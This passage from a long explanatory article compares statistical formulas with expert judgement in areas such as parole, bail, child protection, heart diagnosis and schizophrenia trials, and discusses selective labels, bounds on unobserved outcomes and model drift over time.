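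The derivation uses the true rates, which nobody knows in advance. A real formula has to use past rates, which may come from too few cases or from a population that has since changed. The proof also applies only to predictors who have the same facts. An expert who notices something relevant that is missing from the data can distinguish cases that the formula has to treat as the same.

Suppose 30 out of 100 prisoners in such a group will reoffend. A formula gives each prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending. An expert who thinks the group is mixed gives 50 of them a 10% chance and the other 50 a 50% chance. The expert may have real insight, or may be sorting the prisoners no better than chance.

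| Predictor | Reoffenders among the 50 given 10% | Reoffenders among the 50 given 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (30% for everyone) | – | – | 0.21 |
| Expert without insight | 15 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Expert with insight | 5 | 25 | 0.17 |

The expert with insight clearly beats the formula, and the expert without insight does worse than someone who ignores every difference between the prisoners. But the parole board can't tell which expert it has hired until it sees the outcomes, because both experts' files contain the same percentages, and both experts may feel equally sure and give equally good reasons.

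Meehl gave a famous example of useful insight. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a table of past behaviour gives him a 90% chance of going this Friday. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg would put the chance near zero. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but said we should score their exceptions like any other prediction, by checking how often a clinician has been right when saying "this one is different".

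People agree on overriding the formula for Professor Glotz because they know how a broken leg affects a person's plans. A social worker who feels that a family is safer than its file suggests may have noticed something just as decisive, or may simply like the parents. We could use Meehl's test to find out which, but it requires a record of earlier exceptions and how they turned out. Without such a record, the test can't justify either allowing the social worker's exceptions or forbidding them.

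### Noise, and models of judges

People are also inconsistent. A doctor who reads the same file twice, weeks apart, may reach different conclusions. Psychologists call this unwanted variation noise, and a 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg showed how much it reduces accuracy.

Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of patients and asked them to decide whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The study had 861 patients, each with an independent diagnosis. He worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give to each of the test's 11 scales, and used these weights to produce 29 formulas, each imitating one clinician. He then tested the clinicians and the formulas on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, as Kahneman and Klein recount.

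The formula did better than the clinician even though everything in it came from the clinician. It uses only the clinician's usual weights and leaves out departures from them, such as giving one scale more importance for a particular patient. If those departures had mostly reflected insight, the formula would have done worse than the clinician, so they must have been mostly noise. Kuncel and colleagues report that in later research, too, judges added little or no predictive value beyond a good formula.

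An analyst can model a judge using only the judge's past judgements. The method is attractive where feedback is sparse because it doesn't require data on outcomes. An agency could build a formula from its best social workers' decisions without waiting ten years to see how the children fared.

But the model keeps any error that the judge makes consistently. Suppose each defendant in a group has a 30% chance of reoffending, and a judge estimates 40% on some days and 60% on others. By the formula above, the judge's errors add 0.05 to the best possible Brier score on average. A model of the judge would predict 50% every time, which removes the noise and reduces the added error to 0.04. The remaining error, which was most of the original, comes from estimates that are still 20 percentage points too high. Averaging models of ten judges would not help if all ten had learned to overestimate the risk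 in the same way. Nobody would notice the problem by looking at the model, because its predictions would closely match the judges' own.

Kahneman and Klein use noise to explain why formulas have the greatest advantage when all the cues are weak. Statistics can detect a weak relationship that a person would miss, and a formula then uses it every time. The formulas' predictions are still often wrong, but less often than the experts'. The studies haven't found clinicians missing strong, simple cues that a formula could use, and people usually find such cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas also do better in very predictable settings, such as driving an airport train, where people fail through occasional lapses of attention.

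### Formulas that need few outcomes

Analysts can also build a formula without outcome data or a judge to copy. They choose factors that plausibly matter, decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, put them on a common scale and add them up with equal weights. For example, the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. Burgess's parole score also used equal weights, and experts chose its factors.

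The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the case for such formulas in the 1970s. Grove and Meehl cite a large body of theory and examples showing that equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, do remarkably well. The choice of weights matters less when the factors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose one university counts school grades twice as heavily as a test score, and another counts them equally. Good students usually do well on both, so the two universities will rank their applicants in nearly the same order.

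Weights fitted to outcomes do somewhat better than equal weights when there are many outcomes to fit. In the 136 studies, weighted formulas beat simple sums. But fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in one sample. Grove and Meehl note that when the ideal weights differ between two populations, equal weights usually do better than weights fitted to the other population. An organisation with few cases of its own can also take its weights from published research or from experts, as Neumann (2021) and Kuncel and colleagues describe.

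A formula with equal weights can still predict well as long as each factor counts in the right direction. Kuncel and colleagues say that in personnel research no factor has ever been seen to switch from helping to harming. This may not hold in other fields. The experienced nurses who recognised infections in newborns used a few signs that were the opposite of those in adults. A formula that experts built from adult medicine would have counted those signs in the wrong direction, and nobody would have known without the blood tests.

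An equal-weight score also ranks cases without giving the probability of the outcome. A parolee with 14 points is probably a better risk than one with 8, but his chance of reoffending could be 5% or 40%. To estimate it, someone has to count how many earlier parolees with 14 points reoffended. An agency offering 100 places on a support programme to the families at greatest risk may need only the ranking, but a judge deciding whether the risk is high enough to justify jail needs the probability.

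### Predicting reoffending with and without feedback

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) appeared to show that courts' risk tools predict reoffending no better than ordinary people do. It tested COMPAS, a commercial program used by US courts. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

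Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained only five facts, all relevant, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Because 48% of the defendants had been rearrested, participants could not make the mistake of neglecting a low base rate. Judges usually have to read a long case file, predict an outcome with a lower base rate, and work without feedback.

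Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these features. Under the original conditions, they got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The result changed when they asked about rearrest for violent crime, which happened in only 11% of cases.

| Predictor of violent rearrest | Share of yes-or-no predictions that were right |
|---|---|
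| COMPAS | 89% |
| A simple statistical model | 89% |
| People with feedback after each case | 83% |
| People without feedback | 60% |
| Saying "no" every time | 89% |

Participants without feedback predicted far too many violent crimes, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. Participants with feedback gradually corrected this error, and the table gives their accuracy on the last ten cases. So they learned something from feedback that they had not learned from being told the base rate.

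In the last row, COMPAS got 89% right, but a rule that never predicted violence would have done as well, so that figure is weak evidence that the tool can judge risk. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well people and statistical tools ranked offenders by risk. One set of data covered people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison. When participants who had detailed descriptions but no feedback ranked these people, the riskier half contained 58% of those who went back, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. An established risk questionnaire put 74% of them in the riskier half, and the researchers' own statistical model put 80% there. Extra information improved the model's rankings but made little difference to the participants' rankings.

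These results support using a tool over unaided guesswork, at least for ranking defendants by risk. They don't show how professionals would compare, since the participants were members of the public. Scientific American reported in 2020 that the researchers behind the earlier experiment also contested the new findings. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' risk estimates and later tell them what happened. They expect this to stop judges from overestimating risk in general, but think it might not make them much better at judging which defendants are riskier. The feedback would cover only defendants whom judges had released.

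### Do more data and better methods help?

If formulas win by using weak cues consistently, a more powerful formula with more cues might win by more. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a large contest, using a study that had followed American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

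The researchers could train their models on the answers from half of the families. The organisers held back the rest to score the entries. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, many made with machine learning.

The organisers scored each entry by the proportion by which it reduced squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction, the score is the proportional improvement in Brier score over always forecasting the base rate. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

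The organisers had also built a very simple model that used only four facts: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse. The teams had used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. Nearly all the teams failed on the same families, typically those where something unusual had happened. For example, the errors were large for families that had been evicted and small for the rest.

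Agreement between many models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. If 160 teams train models on the same records, all of the models can miss what the records leave out.

Salganik and colleagues warn that the contest covered only six outcomes in one survey. The data also had far more facts per family than families, which makes it hard to tell real patterns from coincidences. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) addresses the first limit with millions of models, thousands for each of hundreds of outcomes. Most outcomes were still hard to predict, and the best models again improved little on an extremely simple one. Some types of outcome were only slightly more predictable than others. The contest's poor results were therefore probably not due to its choice of six outcomes, but the study doesn't show whether a different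 kind of data would allow better predictions.

Two recent studies of reoffending suggest that new information can help where general knowledge does not. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model, which had probably been trained on a great deal of text about reoffending, could add anything to the recorded facts about a group of defendants. Its predictions explained nothing beyond what those facts already did, and the facts explained very little. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to analyse written exchanges between residents of low-security correctional facilities. The facilities' ordinary records had little predictive value, but measures taken from the residents' own words predicted reoffending well. In Meehl's day, only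 a clinician could turn such material into data that a formula could use, but a language model can now do it too. The two studies covered different people in different settings, so they are not a direct comparison.

### Five conditions for an algorithm

Klein and other researchers who study experts at work have long argued that formulas suit fewer tasks than their supporters think. In a joint paper with Klein, Kahneman accepted that building and using an algorithm requires five things: confidence that the list of variables is adequate, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and little risk that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Consumer lending meets these conditions better than child protection or nuclear warning does, and well enough for algorithms to have largely replaced loan officers. Kahneman and Klein judge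 this change an unequivocal improvement because decisions are fairer, faster and less expensive.

| Condition | Child protection | Nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate variables | Doubtful, because files mostly record a family's contact with public agencies | Partly, because physics shows what a missile launch should look like |
| Reliable, measurable outcome | Removal from home is easy to measure, but harm at home often stays hidden | Yes, since an attack would be unmistakable |
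| Similar past cases | Many referrals, few deaths | No attacks |
| Benefits justify the cost | Probably | Yes, if the system works |
| Stable conditions | No, since laws, services and agency practice change | No, since adversaries change their weapons and try to avoid detection |

Failure of the third condition is obvious because there is nothing to train a model on. Failures of the second and fifth are easier to overlook. For example, a developer with no record of harm to children can instead train a model on whether officials removed children from their homes. The software will still produce an accuracy figure, but it will measure only how well the model predicts what officials do.

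Formulas can become less accurate as conditions change. Recht observes that statistical rules often lose accuracy quickly, and that technology companies constantly retrain theirs for this reason. Medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years. A company that predicts which advertisement people will click on can see its accuracy fall almost at once, but an agency that predicts how children will fare over ten years would have to wait about that long, and would keep using the old model in the meantime.

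The cost condition also looks different where feedback is sparse, because finding out whether a formula works can be expensive. Applying one is normally cheap. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision, but that leaves out the cost of testing the formula. For coma patients, testing a formula meant finding hospitals that kept patients on life support and following those patients for a year.

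### The same record of outcomes

Computers avoid some of the limits on human experience. A neurologist learns from the coma patients at one or two hospitals, remembers the striking cases best and may judge the same scan differently on a bad day. A model can learn from patients at 50 hospitals, weigh them all equally and give the same answer to the same scan every time. These advantages would help predict any outcome that the 50 hospitals had recorded properly.

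Records from 50 hospitals don't help predict outcomes that never occurred at any of them. If all 50 withdraw life support whenever a certain test result appears, their records will contain no patient who had that result and woke up. The model will then put such a patient's chance of waking close to zero, just as the neurologist does, but its estimate will look much better supported because it is based on thousands of cases.

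Grove and Meehl suggested a test for clinicians who doubted that a formula from elsewhere would work on their own patients. The clinic would carry on as usual for a couple of years while a trainee or clerk tallied the hits and misses, and a few hundred cases would be enough to decide. This is good advice for a clinic predicting which patients will drop out of therapy. At the 50 hospitals, the tally would be misleading because it would count every death after doctors withdrew life support as a correct prediction, even if the patient might have survived with continued treatment.

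## What if outcomes are seen only for some cases?

A court that kept the same kind of tally for bail could not record outcomes for jailed defendants, because they cannot skip a hearing. Because of these selective labels, a model trained on the court's records learns only from released defendants, although the court wants predictions for all defendants.

### Why more cases do not help

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, with the same age, charge and criminal record. In the courtroom, the judge sees that 50 of them have brought a relative or an employer who promises to get them to the hearing. She releases those 50, and five fail to appear. 20 of the other 50 would have failed to appear if she had released them too. The true rate for this kind of file is therefore 25%, but a model trained on the court's records will estimate it as 10%.

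If the court collected 100,000 such files, the model would still predict 10%, with a smaller margin of error. The judge acted on a fact that is missing from the file, so the people she released differ from the people she jailed even when their files are the same. The better she is at spotting reliable defendants, the more the model underestimates the risk of those she jails.

The problem would be much smaller if judges used only what is in the file. Released defendants would then be a fair sample of everyone with the same file. Statisticians call this assumption missing at random. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that under this assumption researchers can work out how accurate and fair an algorithm is for the whole population, as long as every kind of defendant has some chance of release. Without it, they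 warn, the observed outcomes may overstate a model's accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a regulator who relied on an overstated figure could approve the wrong system.

### Setting limits on what nobody saw

Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 60 of those released fail to appear. The rate for all 1,000 would be 6% if none of the 400 jailed defendants would have failed to appear, and 46% if all of them would have. The records are consistent with any rate in this range, so narrowing it requires an assumption about the 400.

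| Assumption about the 400 jailed defendants | How many of them would have failed to appear | Rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 400 | 6% to 46% |
| At least as risky as released defendants | 40 to 400 | 10% to 46% |
| At least as risky, and at most five times as risky | 40 to 200 | 10% to 26% |
| At least as risky, and at most twice as risky | 40 to 80 | 10% to 14% |
| Exactly as risky | 40 | 10% |

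Most people would accept that jailed defendants are at least as risky as released ones, since judges are trying to jail the risky ones. The cap on how much riskier they are is harder to defend. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tried a series of caps to see whether their conclusions about judges held. This is good practice, because no one can tell from the 600 known outcomes which cap is right. Someone who reports a rate of 10% to 26% should also report the cap of five, so that readers who think it is too low can work out a wider range.

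### Lenient and strict judges

Researchers can narrow the range by comparing judges, without guessing about the jailed defendants. In New York City, cases in the same courtroom and on the same shift reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

Suppose the judges who released 600 of 1,000 defendants have more lenient colleagues who released 900 of 1,000 similar defendants, and that 135 of those 900 failed to appear. Only 100 outcomes are missing from the lenient judges' record, so between 135 and 235 of their 1,000 defendants would have failed to appear if all had been released. Apart from chance differences, the same range applies to the strict judges' defendants. Of the defendants the strict judges released, 60 failed to appear, so between 75 and 175 of the 400 they jailed would have done so if released, or 19% to 44%. The rate among those they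 released was 10%, so the jailed defendants were not "exactly as risky", and the cap of two is only just possible.

The same idea can test an algorithm. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls its version contraction. The researcher starts with the 900 defendants whom the lenient judges released and treats the 300 whom the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed. That leaves 600 released defendants, as many as the strict judges released, and all their outcomes are known. If 45 of them failed to appear, compared with 60 of those the strict judges released, the algorithm chose better. Strictly speaking, the better result comes from the lenient judges and the algorithm together, because the lenient judges had already jailed 100 people.

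*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied machine learning to New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on release. It used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes. In one simulation, following the algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Every category of crime would fall, including violent crime, and racial disparities could be reduced at the same time.

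These gains are large, but no court has achieved them by following the algorithm. A simulation that frees people whom judges jailed must estimate how they would have behaved, and lenient judges provide evidence only about the kinds of people they released. Rambachan (2022) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that the comparison also assumes that all judges have the same priorities, that those priorities don't depend on the defendant's characteristics, and that no judge has better private information than another. If lenient judges release more people because they are unusually good at predicting who will return to court, the comparison attributes some of their skill to the algorithm.

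When a researcher compares an algorithm with a judge, the missing outcomes that matter are those of defendants whom the algorithm would release but the judge jailed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains this with small loans. If a loan officer accepted an applicant whom the AI would reject, the repayment record shows which of them was right. But there is no such record for applicants whom the AI would accept and the officer rejected, because they never got a loan. Suppose that an algorithm would also release 600 of the strict judges' 1,000 defendants, and that the judges released 500 of these 600. If 35 of the 500 failed to appear, the algorithm's total would be between 35 and 135, depending on how many of the 100 whom the judges jailed would have failed to appear. The judges' total was 60, so the algorithm could be much better or much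 worse.

Researchers can get an exact answer if they instead ask whether an algorithm's advice improves judges' decisions. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for analysing trials that randomly assign cases to judges with or without AI advice. Suppose the judges in each group see 1,000 defendants and release 600, of whom 60 fail to appear without advice and 50 with it. Because assignment is random, about the same number of people in each group would fail to appear if released. The advised judges released ten fewer of them, so they must have jailed ten more, and therefore jailed ten fewer people who would have come back. The unknown total of would-be absentees cancels out, so this holds whether it is 100 or 400. The trial doesn't show how the algorithm would perform on its own, although pooling both groups gives a narrower range for its performance than either group alone.

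None of these comparisons helps with defendants whom every judge jails. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) suggests using experts' consistent decisions to fill in missing labels when there is reason to think that the consistency comes from expertise. This is sensible for a patient on whom every surgeon would operate immediately, but it's riskier for bail, because judges who never see such defendants released could all be making the same mistake.

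### Do judges make predictable mistakes?

Rambachan asked whether individual judges misjudge risk, and first proved that nobody can answer the question without assumptions. A judge who jails someone whose file looks low-risk and releases someone whose file looks high-risk may have learned something in the courtroom. The judge may also have aims other than preventing missed hearings, such as sparing young defendants from jail.

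Rambachan's test therefore needs a limit on how risky the jailed defendants could be, which comes from the records of lenient judges, and a list of the characteristics that might affect a judge's priorities, such as the defendant's race and age. The test compares defendants who share those characteristics. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with worrying files, and 40% of them fail to appear. The same judge jails others of the same race and age who have reassuring files. Based on the lenient judges' records, at most 15% of these would have failed to appear. Whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom, swapping some people between the two groups would have led to fewer missed hearings with the same number in jail, so the judge must have misjudged the risk.

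Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each with at least 5,000. When the test allowed judges' priorities to depend on defendants' race and age, they found that at least five of the 25 (20%) made systematic prediction mistakes. When it allowed priorities to depend on other sets of characteristics, the share was as high as 32%. The judges reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants whom a statistical model placed among the riskiest fifth or the safest fifth, and the test detected none in the middle of the range.

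The 20% is a minimum, because a judge can pass the test and still make mistakes that can't be detected from the available records. But the finding depends on how well the list captures judges' priorities. For example, a judge might be reluctant to jail a single parent, who might also be more likely to miss a hearing for lack of childcare. If the records leave out family circumstances, this judge's leniency could look like a mistake about risk. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform.

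The results support a limited use of algorithms. Rambachan compared policies by their worst possible result given the missing outcomes, counting both missed hearings and people in jail. For judges who failed the test, letting an algorithm decide only the extreme cases did at least as well as the judges themselves, and up to 20% better. Letting it decide all of their cases could make the worst result up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight a policymaker gave to needless detention.

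### When doctors test only some patients

Doctors have the same problem when a diagnosis requires an invasive test. To confirm that a heart artery is blocked, they have to pass a thin tube into it, and they do this only for patients they are worried about. If researchers check a diagnostic rule only on the patients who were tested, it may look much better or worse than it is. Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

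Researchers can still learn something about untested patients, because a missed heart attack often has later consequences. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used such consequences in a 2022 study of how doctors test for heart attacks in emergency care. They found that doctors tested many patients whom an algorithm rated low risk and who did not benefit. Doctors also failed to test some patients whom it rated high risk and who later suffered serious harm, including death. Mullainathan and Obermeyer supported these findings by comparing shifts in which more patients were tested with shifts in which fewer were, much as others have compared lenient and strict judges.

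Selective testing can also lead a model to rank untested patients' risk in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from patients who had all had the invasive test. The models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Among tested patients, they had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is random guessing. The researchers then applied the models to about 66,000 emergency visits in which doctors had ordered neither the invasive test nor a stress test, and checked whether the risk scores predicted major heart problems or death within 30 days. The AUCs were 0.38 to 0.48, which means that patients who came to harm tended to have lower risk scores than patients who did not.

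The explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors rarely order an invasive test for someone with a normal ECG unless the symptoms or blood results are alarming, so the patients with normal ECGs who are tested are unusually sick. The invented figures below show what a model would learn from these patients.

| ECG | Disease among tested patients | Disease among untested patients |
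|---|---|---|
| Normal (1,000 patients) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 10 of 940 (1%) |
| Abnormal (200 patients) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG indicates a higher risk than an abnormal one. That is true of the tested patients, so checking the model on more of them would confirm it, but it is badly wrong for everyone else.

The evidence fits this explanation. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on about 13,600 Chinese patients, all of whom had received the invasive test. Models trained to detect three types of heart attack still had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 among the untested emergency patients. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.31. In simulations, the reversal required both selective testing and disease that the ECG could not show. Correcting for which ECGs led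 to testing did not prevent it. The correction had to include the other information that doctors had acted on, which a model given only ECGs lacks.

Harm within 30 days is an imperfect substitute for the missing test results. Some patients with a missed diagnosis stay well for a month, and others die of something else. Some patients may also go untested because they are too ill for the procedure, although the dataset excludes some whose condition affected whether they could have the test. These problems could more easily explain weak predictions among untested patients than why the heart attack models kept working while the angina model reversed.

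### What can be certified about the worst errors?

A hospital may care less about a model's average error than about its worst errors, which could be hidden among the cases without known outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies the average size of the worst errors, such as the worst 5%, which statisticians call conditional value-at-risk. The range of possible values for this average can stay wide even with unlimited data. Suppose outcomes are known for a quarter of a population, and half of these are "yes". A model that always predicts "yes" and one that always predicts "no" look equally good on the known cases. But if all the hidden outcomes are "no", the model that predicts "no" is far better, and the reverse is true if they are all "yes".

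Mansouri narrows the range by assuming a limit on how much the odds of the outcome differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded facts. In the bail example, the odds that a released defendant fails to appear are 1 to 9. If the odds for jailed defendants differ by at most a factor of two, they must lie between 1 to 18 and 2 to 9, so 5% to 18% of jailed defendants would fail to appear. The rate for all 1,000 defendants would be 8% to 13%. A limit of two would be too low in this example, because the lenient judges' record implies that at least 19% of jailed defendants would fail to appear.

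Once someone has chosen a limit, the method can certify that, for every set of hidden outcomes the limit allows, a model's worst errors stay below an acceptable level or are smaller than another model's. The certificate also accounts for sampling error. In simulations with a limit of two, raising the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width of the certified range from 0.61 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. More data could not have brought the width below 0.09, because that part of the uncertainty came from the hidden outcomes.

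Mansouri tested the approach on 53,367 loans whose repayment was known, by hiding about 55% of the outcomes and trying to rank three models by their worst 5% of errors. With the correct limit of three, the method settled 37 of 60 comparisons, all correctly. Assuming instead that hidden and observed loans were alike settled every comparison, but 16 of 120 answers were wrong when comparisons on the worst 10% of errors were included.

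The certificate can't show that the limit is right. When Mansouri set it below two in the same experiment, none of the estimated ranges, before widening for sampling error, contained the true value. The method also requires some observed outcomes for every kind of case. The lender had issued no loans to applicants with credit scores below 660, who made up nearly half of all applications in 2012, so any estimate for them depended on extending a pattern seen in other people.

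A better remedy is to recover some of the hidden outcomes. In the loan experiment, revealing about 16% of them removed 61% of the uncertainty when Mansouri chose the most informative cases, compared with 16% when the cases were chosen at random. A hospital could recover outcomes by tracing patients who went elsewhere for later care. A court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so it would need different evidence, such as the outcomes of defendants released at random.

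### Predictions that fail in a new setting

The records of a single clinic or trial are selective too, even if they include every patient's outcome, because they cover only the people who came there and the treatment they received. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), using five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They used 217 pieces of information about each patient to predict whether symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of remissions and non-remissions that a model gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

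| How the researchers tested the models | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same patients the model had learned from | 0.72 |
| On other patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On patients from a different trial | 0.54 |
| On one trial, after learning from the other four | 0.54 |

When predictions were carried from one trial to another, they beat chance in only three of the 20 pairings. Chekroud and colleagues suggested that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the right information or enough of it, or that the outcomes may have depended on details of each trial. They found little evidence that predictions would carry over even between the most similar trials, so matching patients better did not seem to be the solution.

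Later work suggests that the poor results were partly due to the models. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) argued that 217 predictors were too many for fewer than 1,500 patients, because a model can easily fit chance patterns in useless predictors. The study used 33 predictors and data from 18 trials, including the earlier five. Models trained on 384 patients reached a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Models trained on 4,384 patients reached 0.63, and 0.68 on three further trials not used in training. When the researchers added meaningless predictors as a test, the balanced accuracy of one type of model fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

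They also checked whether the trials differed by leaving out one trial at a time and predicting its results from the rest. In 16 of 18 trials, the predictions were about as accurate as for a random group of patients of the same size. This is good evidence against the idea that each trial was unique. The researchers had picked the 33 predictors partly because they looked promising in earlier analyses, which may have slightly inflated the accuracy. But a separate study, *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025), reached similar accuracy with different data. It trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people with a first episode of psychosis, then tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for remission was 0.64 to 0.66.

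Predictions about schizophrenia can therefore carry over from one trial to another, but they are weak, and a good result within one trial is a poor guide to how weak. The trials are also missing outcomes, as only 4,634 of the 6,689 patients who entered the 18 trials had a recorded result at four weeks. The accuracy figures exclude patients who left early because the drug was not working, and adding more trials with the same kind of dropout would not show how well a model predicts for them.

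## What if the recorded outcome is late, a substitute, or changed by the prediction?

Even if a hospital recorded an outcome for every patient, a model trained on those records could still be unreliable. The outcomes may be years old, may measure something only loosely related to what the doctors care about, or may depend on what the doctors did after seeing a prediction.

### Outcomes that arrive late

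Suppose a hospital wants to predict who will be alive five years after an operation. In 2026, the most recent patients with a known five-year outcome had their surgery in 2021. A model trained on them reflects the patients and treatments of 2021, and the hospital can't fully check its predictions for patients treated in 2026 until 2031.

Conditions can change before a late outcome is recorded. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI after deployment, distinguishes changes in the patients from changes in how staff work and record information. For example, if a field that nurses used to fill in is left blank in a new computer system, a model may misjudge patients even though they are no different from last year's.

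Models often become less accurate with age, even when conditions don't change suddenly. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets about hospital waiting times, flight delays, share prices and the weather. They trained each model on a year of data and measured its errors at later dates. They chose data without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first, but accuracy still declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models deteriorated gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

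Vela and colleagues could measure this decline because outcomes such as the next day's temperature are known quickly. A hospital predicting five-year survival would not see a similar decline until years later.

Some models remain useful years after training. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on patients from 2017. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* studied intensive care in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. Many individual risk factors became more or less important over the decade, but the changes partly cancelled out. The model still ranked later patients well, although it overstated their risk of death. Staff can correct this overstatement, called level drift in the study,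 by adjusting the average risk. Correcting wrong weights, called structural drift, requires refitting the whole model, and both corrections require recent outcomes.

A model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses for more than five million people a year seems to have drifted mainly in the milder way. It estimates a veteran's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The agency trained it on 2016 data and began using it in 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) looks at the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. Of those flagged in 2016, 18.3% went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. The researchers found no significant drift before the pandemic.

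This large apparent loss of skill came mostly from a fall in the outcome's base rate, from 3.8% to 3.0% of all veterans. In both years, the flagged veterans were nearly five times as likely as the average veteran to have the outcome, and they accounted for about 48% of all cases, so the model ranked people about as well as before. If sick veterans avoided hospitals during the pandemic, the fall in admissions did not mean better health.

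Delay can also bias a model's measured accuracy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites experiments by Parreira and Prati on 11 datasets, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the measurement is only out of date. It becomes biased if one outcome arrives sooner than the other. For example, a bank may learn of a default within months but must wait ten years to learn that a borrower has fully repaid a ten-year loan. Early results therefore make borrowers look riskier than they are.

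Some monitoring software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities, without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of survival. If it is well calibrated, about 90 will survive, so the software reports that predicting survival for all of them would be 90% accurate. If a new infection then cuts survival to 70% without changing anything in the patients' files, the software still reports 90%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates are typically too high when the relation between the recorded facts and the outcome changes.

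Checking whether the files look different would not reveal the problem either. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) proposes a stress test instead. The test simulates the data, weakens one relationship step by step and records when the model's accuracy becomes unacceptable. If the simulation is realistic, this can show that a model would still be accurate enough if some relationship weakened by 30%, but not whether that relationship has already weakened by 50%.

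### Health spending as a proxy for illness

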